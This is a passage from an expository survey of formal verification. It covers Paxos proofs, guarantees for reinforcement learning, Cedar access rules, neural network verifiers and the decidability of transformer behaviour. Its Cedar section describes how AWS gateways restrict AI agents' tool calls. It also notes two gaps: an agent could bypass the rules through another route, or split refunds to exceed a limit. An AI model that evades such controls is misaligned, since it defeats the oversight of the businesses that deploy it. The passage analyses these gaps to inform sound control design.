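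Paxos proceeds in numbered rounds, each with an owner. The owner asks the other machines to join its round. A machine that joins promises to ignore lower-numbered rounds from then on, and reports its most recent vote. Once a majority has joined, the owner proposes the value from the reported vote with the highest round number, or any value if no votes were reported. The group decides on a value when a majority votes for it in the same round. The specification is that the group never decides on two different values.

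The heater's verifier could list every reachable state, but no finite list can cover Paxos, which has to work for any number of machines and rounds. Padon and colleagues instead use an *inductive invariant*, a statement that is true at the start, remains true after every possible step, and implies the specification. A person supplies the invariant, and a solver looks for a step from a state where it is true to one where it is false. If that search stays within EPR, the solver can always either find such a step or prove that none exists.

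The natural description of Paxos falls outside EPR because its quantifiers form a cycle from machines to rounds and back. One of its conditions is that for every machine in a majority, there is a round and a value in that machine's report. Part of the invariant is that for certain rounds, values and majorities, there is a machine that has moved on to a higher round.

Padon and colleagues broke the loop by adding two relations to the model. One records that a machine has left a round, and the other records that it has joined a round, without the details of its report. A condition previously written as "there is a report such that ..." can use one of the new relations instead. Software generates the code that updates these relations and checks that the rewritten protocol behaves like the original.

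Their first attempt failed because the solver found a state in which a machine counted as having joined a round but had sent no report, so the owner overlooked its earlier vote and proposed a different value. Paxos can never reach that state, but the invariant didn't exclude it, and the obvious statement that would exclude it brings back the loop. Padon and colleagues rewrote the proposal step to use the votes themselves rather than the reports of them. They then used a separate EPR check to prove that this change makes no difference in any state the protocol can reach.

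After the rewriting, the solver verified basic Paxos in about one second on a laptop. The slowest of the five variants took about five seconds on average, and no run timed out. The solver never finished on the original formulas. Even with a cap of two values and 16 rounds, nine out of ten runs on basic Paxos hit the five-minute limit.

Padon and colleagues describe finding the new relations as the most creative part of the work, although they could reuse most of it across the variants. Their model orders rounds but leaves out arithmetic, and it represents majorities only as objects, any two of which share a machine. This is enough for the proof, which covers the protocol's design but not the code that companies run. The method can also fail on a safe protocol, because the required invariant may not fit into EPR. The published rule for proposing commands in Stoppable Paxos did not fit, so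 Padon and colleagues replaced it with a more permissive rule and proved that one safe. The proof still covers the original, since the new rule allows everything the old one did.

Paxos is good evidence that decidable logics are expressive enough for serious work. But it is only one specification, of a protocol that experts had studied for years, and expressing it in a decidable logic also took experts.

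### Goals that an agent can learn with a guarantee

The verifiers of Paxos and the heater work from a description of the system. A reinforcement learning agent starts without such a description of its surroundings and learns by trial and error, which limits the goals for which it can offer guarantees. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, determine exactly which goals in linear temporal logic can still be guaranteed. This logic describes a single course of events with operators such as "next", "always" and "eventually".

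Because a learning algorithm never has complete information, Yang and colleagues require only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent ends up with a behaviour whose chance of achieving the goal is within ε of the best possible. The algorithm must do this in every environment and for any ε and δ, and the number of trials may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They prove that this is possible if and only if the goal is *finitary*, which means that some fixed number of steps always settles whether the agent has achieved it. For example, "the door opens within 100 steps" is finitary, while "the door eventually opens" and "the alarm never sounds" are not.

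Their proof uses pairs of environments that are hard to tell apart. Suppose that a robot faces a door with two buttons. Each press of one button opens the door with probability p, and each press of the other jams it forever with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The robot can practise as often as it likes, with a fresh door whenever it wants one, but it doesn't know p or which button is which. If the goal is that the door eventually opens, always pressing the right button succeeds with certainty and always pressing the wrong one never succeeds. Until the robot has seen a door open or jam, it can only guess. To be right with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least

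N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

practice presses. For 95 per cent confidence this is about 2,300 presses if p is one in a thousand, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p could be smaller still, no number of presses is enough for every door.

A deadline lets the robot know in advance how long to practise, because it makes very rare events unimportant. Suppose the door must open within 100 presses, and we accept a loss of five percentage points in the chance of success. If p is below 0.0005, even the right button has less than a 5 per cent chance of opening the door in time, so the loss from choosing the wrong one is within the limit. If p is larger, about 4,600 practice presses are enough to identify the right button with 95 per cent confidence.

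The heater's specification is not finitary either, but the verifier could prove it because the proof assumed a world model. The learner, by contrast, has to work in any environment.

Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms that learn such goals, and found that the number of trials they needed rose steeply as p fell. They list ways around the theorem, each of which gives something up. Developers can set a deadline. They can declare a minimum for the probabilities in the environment, but this restricts the world model, and the guarantee fails if the declaration is wrong. They can let the algorithm report whatever ε it has achieved, but this may be 1, which guarantees nothing. Or they can change what the operators mean, for example by discounting events in the distant future, but then the guarantee is for a different goal.

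### Cedar

Businesses already use Cedar, a restricted language for writing access rules from Amazon Web Services (AWS), to limit what AI agents may do. In *Cedar* (2024), Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues describe how they designed the language so that software could answer questions about the rules automatically. Each rule permits or forbids an action by a user on a resource, possibly under conditions. Cedar denies any action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any that permit it.

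The policy language Cedar leaves out general loops. Its rules can't change any data or remember anything from one request to the next, and in the version Cutler and colleagues describe, they can multiply a number only by a constant. These limits let a program translate any set of valid rules into a formula that a solver can always decide. The solver can determine whether two sets of rules allow exactly the same requests, or whether a new set allows anything that the old one didn't. Because the translation is sound and complete, the solver neither misses a real difference nor reports one that cannot occur. In tests on three example applications, translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average.

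One of these applications manages to-do lists. Its rules let every user create lists and see the ones they own, except that interns may not create any. Cutler and colleagues replaced the general permission and the exception with a single rule that looked equivalent. The solver found an intern who could see his own lists under the old rules but not under the new one. This mistake is easy to make and to overlook in testing.

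Cedar also avoids a loop of the kind that Padon and colleagues had to remove from Paxos. Users belong to teams, teams can belong to other teams, and no team may contain itself, even indirectly. Stating this last constraint for every team makes the solver's problem undecidable, and leaving it out produces false alarms about teams that cannot exist. The translation therefore states it only for the users, teams and resources mentioned in the rules being checked. These are finite in number, and no rule can depend on any others.

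The restrictions exclude little that ordinary access control needs. Cutler and colleagues could express in Cedar two sets of permissions written for a rival language, one of them modelled on Google Drive. However, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation, so a request may go through when the ignored rule should have blocked it. A separate checker catches most, but not all, of these errors in advance.

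*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* announced in December 2025 a preview of Policy, an AWS feature that applies Cedar rules to AI agents. AWS released it generally in March 2026. Agents act by calling tools, such as a program that issues refunds. A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each call and allows it only if the Cedar rules permit it. Classmethod, in *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, gives the example of a rule that permits refunds only for users with a particular role, and only for amounts under 200.

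This restricts the agent's output. AWS says it chose the design because rules must be easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. The rules apply only to calls that pass through the gateway, so an agent with another route to the refund system could evade them. Users can also write a rule in English and have software convert it to Cedar. The solver can then show which requests the converted rule allows, but it cannot check whether the rule matches what the user meant.

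Cedar alone can't express some rules that a business would plausibly want. The limit of 200 applies to each refund, so an agent could issue fifty refunds of 199 and pay out 9,950. A rule against more than 1,000 in refunds a day needs a running total, and Cedar doesn't store information between requests. For the same reason, it can't require an agent to look up an order before refunding it. A rule also can't check that every attachment in a list is under five megabytes, because Cedar has no loops. Cedar can match simple patterns in text, but it can't determine whether an email is insulting or reveals a trade secret.

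AWS offers other tools for some of these jobs. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that customers can attach their own code to run before or after each tool call. In June 2026, Classmethod reported that Policy also supports Guardrails, AWS's content filters. These additions suggest that customers need more than Cedar can express. Cedar's analysis doesn't cover them, so they resemble the workarounds Doyle and Patil complained about.

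Outside code can instead keep the running total and supply it with each request. A Cedar rule can then forbid any refund that would take the total above 1,000, and the solver can prove that no other rule overrides it. But the proof does not cover whether the supplied total is correct. If two agents issue refunds and the code counts only one agent's, the business can lose far more than 1,000 in a day even though every decision complies with the rule.

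## Neural networks: exact verification, approximate bounds and lost accuracy

Cedar's solver checks rules that people wrote but does not examine the AI model that decides when to request a refund. Other researchers try to prove things about neural networks themselves. Running a network on every allowed input would usually take far too long. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can change by up to two steps in either direction, the photograph has about 10^2,147 possible versions. A verifier therefore has to analyse all of them together.

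### Why exact verification is hard

A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed *weights*, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. In a *ReLU network* this function is relu(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. An image classifier ends with one output for each label and chooses the label with the largest output.

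Some changes to an image are too small for a person to see but still make a classifier choose a wrong label. The specification that researchers check most often, *local robustness*, rules this out around one image. A network is locally robust at an image x with correct label y if it also gives the label y to every image x′ such that

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

Colour values usually run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so ε = 2/255 lets each of them change by two steps.

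A network is easy to verify when the sign of the total inside each ReLU is known. Each ReLU then either passes its total on or outputs zero, so the whole network is a linear function, which standard software can check quickly. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) calls a ReLU *stable* if its total has the same sign for every allowed image. The verifier may have to consider both signs for each unstable ReLU, so k unstable ReLUs can produce 2^k cases. A network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, is therefore likely to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

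Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard, in the worst case, as finding a setting of variables that makes a logical formula true. The designer of one set of test networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) built the networks from such formulas.

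In one construction of this kind, each variable of the formula becomes an input between 0 and 1. For the condition "a or b or not c", a neuron computes relu(c − a − b). When the inputs are 0 or 1, this is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so for such inputs it equals 1 only when every condition holds. Two more neurons per variable compute relu(a) − 2·relu(a − ½), which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these values. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether some input makes the first output 1 and the second output 0 could therefore solve every such formula quickly.

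This result concerns the worst case, which developers can train networks to avoid. Xiao and colleagues started with a network that read handwritten digits with 99.2 per cent accuracy. With ε = 0.1 and up to an hour for each image, their verifier could prove local robustness for only 19 of the first 100 images. They then trained a network in a way that favoured small weights, and deleted the smallest ones. Its accuracy was 99.0 per cent, and the verifier proved local robustness for 89 per cent of the images, with a limit of two minutes each. When they also rewarded stable ReLUs during training, the share rose to 94 per cent and the average time fell to half a second. Making networks easy to verify barely reduced their accuracy on handwritten digits, but photographs were much harder.

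### Bounding the absolute value

A verifier can avoid many of these cases by solving a *relaxation*, an easier problem that covers every behaviour of the original network and perhaps some that cannot occur. Abstract interpretation works this way, so it is sound but sometimes inconclusive.

Suppose a network takes one input x between −1 and 1 and outputs relu(x) + relu(−x). This equals |x|, so the output never exceeds 1. We want to prove the weaker claim that it never exceeds 1.5.

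The relaxation that takes the least computation is *interval arithmetic*, which keeps only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. Since x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, relu(x) and relu(−x) both lie between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic therefore bounds their sum between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once, but the intervals contain no information about how the two neurons are related.

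Splitting the problem at 0 solves this. If x is between 0 and 1, so is relu(x), and relu(−x) is 0, so the sum is at most 1. The same argument covers the other half, with the neurons swapped.

Linear bounds give the same answer without a split. Between −1 and 1, the graph of relu(x) never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so

relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When we add these bounds, x cancels and the sum is at most 1. The upper line and the lower bounds relu(x) ≥ 0 and relu(x) ≥ x enclose the graph in a triangle. This *triangle relaxation* is the most precise relaxation that treats each ReLU separately and uses only linear bounds.

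The leading verifiers combine these methods in a procedure called *branch and bound*. They start with bounds that are quick to calculate, split the problem wherever those bounds are too loose, and calculate new bounds for each part. Given enough time, this settles every question about a ReLU network, apart from errors in the computer's arithmetic. But the number of parts can grow exponentially, so the quality of the bounds largely determines which proofs can be finished in a reasonable time.

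### The same function in a different network

The triangle relaxation gives a loose upper bound for max(x, y), a function almost as simple as |x|. A network can calculate it as y + relu(x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the upper line gives relu(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2. The resulting bound on the output is (x + y + 1)/2, which is 1.5 when x and y are both 1, although the true maximum is 1.

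A *multi-neuron relaxation* considers several quantities together. Here it could use the fact that relu(x − y) is at most 1 − y, because x and y are both at most 1. Adding y to both sides gives the exact bound of 1.

Writing the same function as a different network can also improve the bounds. For example, relu(x) − relu(x − 1) and 1 − relu(1 − relu(x)) both compute the function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. If x lies between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic bounds the first network's output between −1 and 2, and the second's between 0 and 1, which is exact. This quick calculation therefore proves that the output never exceeds 1 for the second network but not for the first.

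Knowing what a class of networks can compute therefore doesn't tell us what we can prove about its members with little computation. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) connects the two by examining which functions can be computed by at least one network with exact bounds. Bounds are exact here if the calculated minimum and maximum are correct for every choice of input ranges. The paper considers *piecewise linear* functions, which consist of flat or straight pieces joined without gaps, because ReLU networks compute functions of this kind. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) later extended the results for multi-neuron relaxations to functions of several inputs.

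| Relaxation | Functions of one input that some network computes with exact bounds | Functions of several inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | All that only rise or only fall, but not the absolute value | Not even max(x, y) |
| Triangle | At least these and all whose slope never decreases, such as the absolute value | Not even max(x, y) |
| Multi-neuron | All piecewise linear functions | All piecewise linear functions |

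The negative results are about exact bounds, but an approximation may be good enough. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any permitted error, some ReLU network has interval bounds within that error. So even interval arithmetic doesn't rule out accurate networks with useful proofs. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a network is small or that training will find it.

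The last row of the table requires a suitable network. For other networks, even the most precise multi-neuron relaxation that handles one layer at a time can fail. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a network's first layers turn its input into a pair of numbers (u, v), which can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The remaining layers calculate |u − 1| + |v − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair that can occur. However, the relaxation has to describe the possible pairs by a *convex* region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The region therefore includes (1, 1), which lies halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2) and would give an output of 0. As a result, the relaxation cannot prove that the output is always above 0.5. Multiplying the output by 1,000 increases the error from 1 to 1,000, so the error has no general limit. Relaxations that handle any fixed number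 of layers together have the same problem.

Mao and colleagues prove that adding neurons to a network, without changing the function it computes, can restore completeness for multi-neuron relaxations. The number of extra neurons grows only polynomially, but they must be chosen to suit the function. In general, this doesn't work for relaxations that treat each ReLU separately. Splitting the inputs into suitable regions also restores completeness, and multi-neuron relaxations need fewer regions. Verification remains NP-complete with either method, so unless every NP-complete problem can be solved efficiently, finding the extra neurons or calculating the relaxation must sometimes take impractically long.

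### Training for proofs

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly it does on the training images. In *adversarial training*, an attack program searches for a harmful change to each image, and training reduces the loss on the changed images. The program may miss the worst change, so a network that withstands it may still be vulnerable to another attack. *Certified training* uses a relaxation to calculate an upper limit on the loss under any allowed change, and adjusts the weights to lower that limit. The resulting networks have tighter bounds, so verifiers can find more proofs for them.

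One might expect the most precise relaxation to work best in training, but interval arithmetic has given better results. According to Baader and colleagues, the loss calculated from intervals is easier to reduce by small adjustments to the weights. But training on intervals alone also lowers accuracy a great deal, so newer methods combine them with an attack program. One of these, MTL-IBP, minimises

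(1 − α) × (loss under attack) + α × (upper limit from intervals).

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it uses only the intervals. Developers choose a value in between and run a branch-and-bound verifier after training.

De Palma's *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) improved a similar method by also training each network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one. The table compares his networks with the adversarially trained networks they imitated, which have the same design. *Ordinary accuracy* is the share of unchanged test images that a network labels correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which the network's label is correct and a verifier also proves local robustness. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs with ten possible labels, and the other two datasets have 200 and 1,000.

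| Test images | ε | Certified training: ordinary accuracy | Certified training: certified accuracy | Adversarial training: ordinary accuracy | Adversarial training: certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 81.6% | 64.4% | 88.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 55.2% | 35.1% | 78.2% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 43.9% | 27.6% | 47.2% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 28.6% | 14.1% | 40.3% | 0.0% |

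Verifying the adversarially trained networks takes so long that De Palma tried it on only the first 500 images of each set. Some other certified networks do slightly better. Ladner and colleagues list one with 83.5 per cent ordinary and 66.0 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and another with 57.2 and 35.5 per cent at 8/255.

Adversarial training also reduces accuracy, so the total loss of accuracy from certification is larger than the table suggests. Networks trained without regard to robustness passed 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 about a decade ago. Those networks were also larger, which accounts for some of the difference, and attack programs easily defeat them. Still, the classifiers certified at 8/255 mislabel more than four in ten unchanged photographs, so they are of little use for most purposes.

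A network without a proof may also be more robust than a certified one. At 2/255, De Palma's attack programs failed to fool his adversarially trained network on 73 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 71 per cent for the certified network. At 8/255 the figures were about 42 and 37 per cent. A stronger attack might reverse the order. For most of the images on which the attacks failed against the adversarially trained networks, researchers have no proof that a stronger attack would fail too. Someone who chooses the certified network gives up ordinary accuracy, and possibly some robustness, to get a proof.

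Larger networks appear to show the same conflict, though verifier timeouts may explain it. Ladner and colleagues list a wider version of the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, with higher ordinary accuracy than the narrower one (85.4 per cent against 83.5) but lower certified accuracy (60.3 per cent against 66.0). The verifier ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of the images for the wider network and 6.6 per cent for the narrower one. If all of those images were robust, robust accuracy would be 74.6 per cent for the wider network and 72.6 per cent for the narrower one, so the wider network may be better on both measures.

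Progress has been slow for larger changes. In 2018, Xiao and colleagues reached certified accuracies of 45.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 20.3 per cent at 8/255. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned old and new methods equally carefully in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, much of the apparent improvement at 8/255 disappeared. They also found that researchers commonly choose a method's settings by its results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images instead, the results were consistently worse, so published figures are probably somewhat too high.

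De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at a perturbation size of 8/255, where a different kind of network does better. In this other kind, no output can change by more than the largest change in any input. If each input can change by at most ε and the leading output is ahead of the others by more than 2ε, no allowed change can reverse the order, so the proof takes a single subtraction. This design makes proofs easy by restricting the functions that the network can compute, and replacing the network with a decision tree would be a more drastic version of the same trade.

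### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each problem has a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for correctly reporting that the specification holds or for finding a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. All tools run on rented computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the main track had 16 sets of problems that year. In 2026 it had 24 sets, containing 3,373 problems.

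The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It solved 3,164 of these problems, or 94 per cent, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry, which looked for a counterexample and then calculated bounds without splitting, solved 46 per cent.

| Problems | Weights and other parameters per network | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
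|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The collision-avoidance problems show how much verifiers have improved. Each problem once took between seconds and days to solve, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

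The overall figure of 94 per cent depends on the choice of problems, though. Almost a third of them involve sentence classification, and without those the winner solved 91 per cent. Entrants vote on which sets of problems to include, and the winning team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24. α,β-CROWN solved 63 per cent of 60 problems from networks produced by certified training. For three fifths of those 60, it had previously either taken more than 100 seconds or failed to solve them.

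A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every specification for VGG-16 but failed on more than a third of those for vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGG-16 specifications let only a single pixel change, while the vision transformer set excluded specifications that a simple method could prove. Transformers also use operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and transformers in language models raise further questions about what is decidable.

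The competition can't establish that a verifier is sound. If a tool wrongly reports that a specification holds, the organisers generally find out only when another tool produces a counterexample. One entry, SobolBox, reports that a specification holds if it finds no violation in a large sample of outputs and a search around the most extreme ones. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound, but it got full marks on two sets of problems. Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 vision transformer specifications hold, while its nearest rival proved 123. This could be a real advance, but the proposers had removed problems with easily found counterexamples, so the set is poor at exposing false proofs.

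Even tools based on sound methods can contain programming errors. Eight of the 13 entries lost points for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, including α,β-CROWN, which was penalised once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such penalties and solved 3,108 problems, although its developers wrote it in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The organisers want to eventually require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a specification holds, so that nobody has to trust the tool.

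### Rounding errors

Most verification methods treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, a computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000 gets 0. If it subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. Two programs that do the same network's calculations in different orders can therefore produce slightly different outputs, which may change the label of an image close to the boundary between two labels.

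Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by up to a small tolerance, which effectively changed the problem. One tool could correctly prove that no counterexample existed within the exact limits while another found an acceptable one just outside them.

The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input with one fixed version of the software. If the outputs meet the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample counts as correct, and the organisers deduct points from tools that reported that the specification holds. If the outputs meet the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earns its points, but the others lose none. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the fixed software also rounds its results.

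A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore fail when the network runs on a real computer. A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds slightly, but the bounds must cover rounding on the hardware and software that will run the network. The developers of one entrant, PyRAT, claim that it does this for calculations on ordinary processors, but not on graphics chips.

### Robustness and safety

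A local robustness proof covers small changes to one image. A certified accuracy of 66 per cent means that a verifier found such proofs for 66 per cent of the test images, and it guarantees nothing about a new photograph. An operator could also run the verifier on the new photograph if a delay of seconds or minutes is acceptable. But without a correct label for that photograph, the verifier can prove only that small changes leave the network's output the same, which is also true of a network that gives every image the same label.

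The changes that a proof covers also differ from most changes that occur in practice. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change the colour values along the edge of an object by far more than 8/255. Some specifications cover more realistic changes. One set in the competition covers movements and turns of a robot's camera. The winner proved 93 of its 100 specifications, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, so its proofs cover only the distortions that the second network can produce.

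When a network controls a machine, safety depends on how the machine responds. One set of problems asks whether a controller keeps a simplified drone stable. The winner proved 68 of the 80 specifications and found counterexamples to the other 12. The simplified drone is itself a small neural network trained to approximate the equations of flight, so the proofs apply to a real drone only if it moves as that network predicts.

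The sentence-classification problems are closest to current concerns about AI systems. They involve two small networks. One detects when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The proposers generated variations of a sentence, converted them too, and drew the smallest box that contained all the results. The specification requires the small network to classify every point in the box correctly. The winner found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but a point in a box need not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The proofs for the other 418 boxes do not cover the language model, and a new way of asking "Are you a robot?" may fall outside every box.

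## Transformers: which limits make their behaviour decidable

The networks in the verification competition take inputs of a fixed size, so a verifier with enough time can settle any question about them. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can take text of any length. The set of possible inputs is then infinite, and some questions about transformers are undecidable. Which questions are undecidable depends on how long the input may be, how precise the arithmetic is and how the network represents positions.

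### Satisfiability

The simplest transformer to analyse is an *encoder*, which reads a whole sequence of symbols and gives one output, such as "spam" or "not spam". It first turns each symbol and its position into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. In each layer, for each position, the encoder scores all the positions, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the positions' lists. This step is called *attention*. A small ReLU network then combines the average with the position's own list. After the final layer, the list at the last position determines the output. Real transformers mostly use *softmax* weights, which are proportional to e^score. Theorists often use *hardmax*, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position, or splits it equally between positions that tie for the highest score.

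*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the *satisfiability problem*, which is to decide whether a given encoder accepts any input. Many safety questions can take this form. Suppose an encoder screens commands for a server and should accept a sequence only if "confirm" comes straight after every "delete". We can add a part that looks for an unconfirmed "delete", and have the combined encoder accept an input if and only if the original accepts it and the new part finds one. The original meets its specification exactly when the combined encoder accepts nothing.

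Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that satisfiability is undecidable for encoders with hardmax attention and embeddings that contain each position's number and the sum of all the numbers up to it. Their proof uses a tiling puzzle with a finite set of tile types, rules about which types may be neighbours, and a prescribed first and last tile. The first row has one tile, the second has two, and so on, and the solver chooses the number of rows. No algorithm can determine for every such puzzle whether it has a solution, because the rows can represent a computer's memory at successive steps of a program, with the last tile appearing only if the program halts.

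For any such puzzle, we can build an encoder that reads a list of tiles, row by row, and accepts exactly the correct solutions. Its first two layers work out each tile's row and column. In the third layer, each tile attends to its neighbours, including the one in the same column of the next row. For a tile in row r, that neighbour is r places later in the list. Small ReLU networks check the rules, and the fourth layer combines the results. The encoder only checks a record of a program's run. It cannot run arbitrary programs itself, because it always finishes after four layers. Still, no algorithm can tell in general whether a valid record exists.

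Limiting precision does not make behaviour decidable if the limit grows with the input, even slowly. For a list of a million tiles, the largest number in the embeddings is about 500 billion, which fits in 39 bits, and doubling the list adds two more bits. The proof therefore still works if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

These proofs need hardmax, and Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether softmax encoders are any easier. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) showed that satisfiability is undecidable even for softmax encoders with two attention layers and no information about positions. A layer that spreads its attention equally computes each symbol's share of the text, and an encoder can use these shares to compare polynomials in the symbol counts. For example, one such encoder accepts a text if the square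 of the number of a's is one more than twice the square of the number of b's, so it accepts "aaabb", since 9 = 2 × 4 + 1. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can determine for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, so none can determine for every encoder of this kind whether it accepts any text.

### Limits on length and precision

A maximum input length makes satisfiability decidable for every computable encoder, because there are only finitely many inputs to try. But for sufficiently expressive encoders, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks, if we measure running time against the maximum length.

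The other way to restore decidability is *fixed-width arithmetic*, which stores every number in the same limited number of bits, whatever the input length. With b bits, an encoder can represent at most 2^b different numbers, which restricts what attention can distinguish. For example, if the smallest positive number is 1/256 and the computer rounds to the nearest value, a layer that spreads its attention equally over 1,000 positions gives each a weight of zero.

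Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange use this to prove that if such an encoder accepts any input, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size. They assume that the positional embedding repeats after a fixed period. A long enough input then contains a stretch you can cut without affecting the output. If the stretch's length is a multiple of the period, the remaining symbols keep their embeddings. Repeating the cut eventually produces a short input that the encoder still accepts, so a verifier only has to search short inputs. EPR is decidable for a similar reason, because any EPR sentence true in some situation is true in a small one.

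"Short" here can still mean more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. For fixed-width encoders with arbitrary position embeddings, satisfiability remains decidable but is NEXPTIME-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. NEXPTIME-hard problems are known to have no polynomial-time algorithms, which has not been proved for NP-complete problems. A sound and complete verifier for all these encoders must therefore be impractically slow on some of them.

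### Small transformers with enormous inputs

The encoders in these proofs let every position attend to every other. Language models usually use *masking*, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that masking can make verification even harder. It studies fixed-precision transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other. Satisfiability for these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Under standard assumptions, any algorithm for it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Checking whether two such transformers accept the same inputs is equally hard.

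The proof relies on a transformer that checks a log of a counter's values. The counter has 2^n binary digits, and each digit in the log has a label of about n bits that gives its place. To check a digit, the transformer attends to the previous digit with the same label. The labels are short, so the transformer's size grows only polynomially with n, but it accepts nothing shorter than a complete count from zero to the maximum. For n = 5, the counter has 32 digits and the log has about 4.3 billion entries. For n = 10, the log has more than 10^308 entries.

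These transformers can express less than finite tables like the heater controller's. For example, they can't determine whether a string of a's has even length, which a table can do. Yet a table that does the same job as one of these transformers may have to be doubly exponentially larger. Satisfiability can be decided for a table in time polynomial in its size, but this doesn't help if the table is too large to write down. Restricting what a class of systems can express therefore doesn't guarantee that its members are easy to verify, because they may encode their behaviour very compactly.

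The problem becomes somewhat easier, falling to NEXPTIME, if attention is further restricted so that it always goes to the earliest position, not the latest, when several tie for the highest score. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for other classes of transformer that cannot encode large counters. They have not determined how compact fixed-precision softmax transformers are, so their lower bound may not hold for the kind of attention that language models use.

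### Deployed language models

A deployed language model has fixed precision and a limited *context*, the amount of text it can process at once. Any precise question about a single reply of limited length is therefore decidable. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 symbols and a context of a million symbols, there are 10^5,000,000 possible full-length prompts, so decidability alone is of no practical use.

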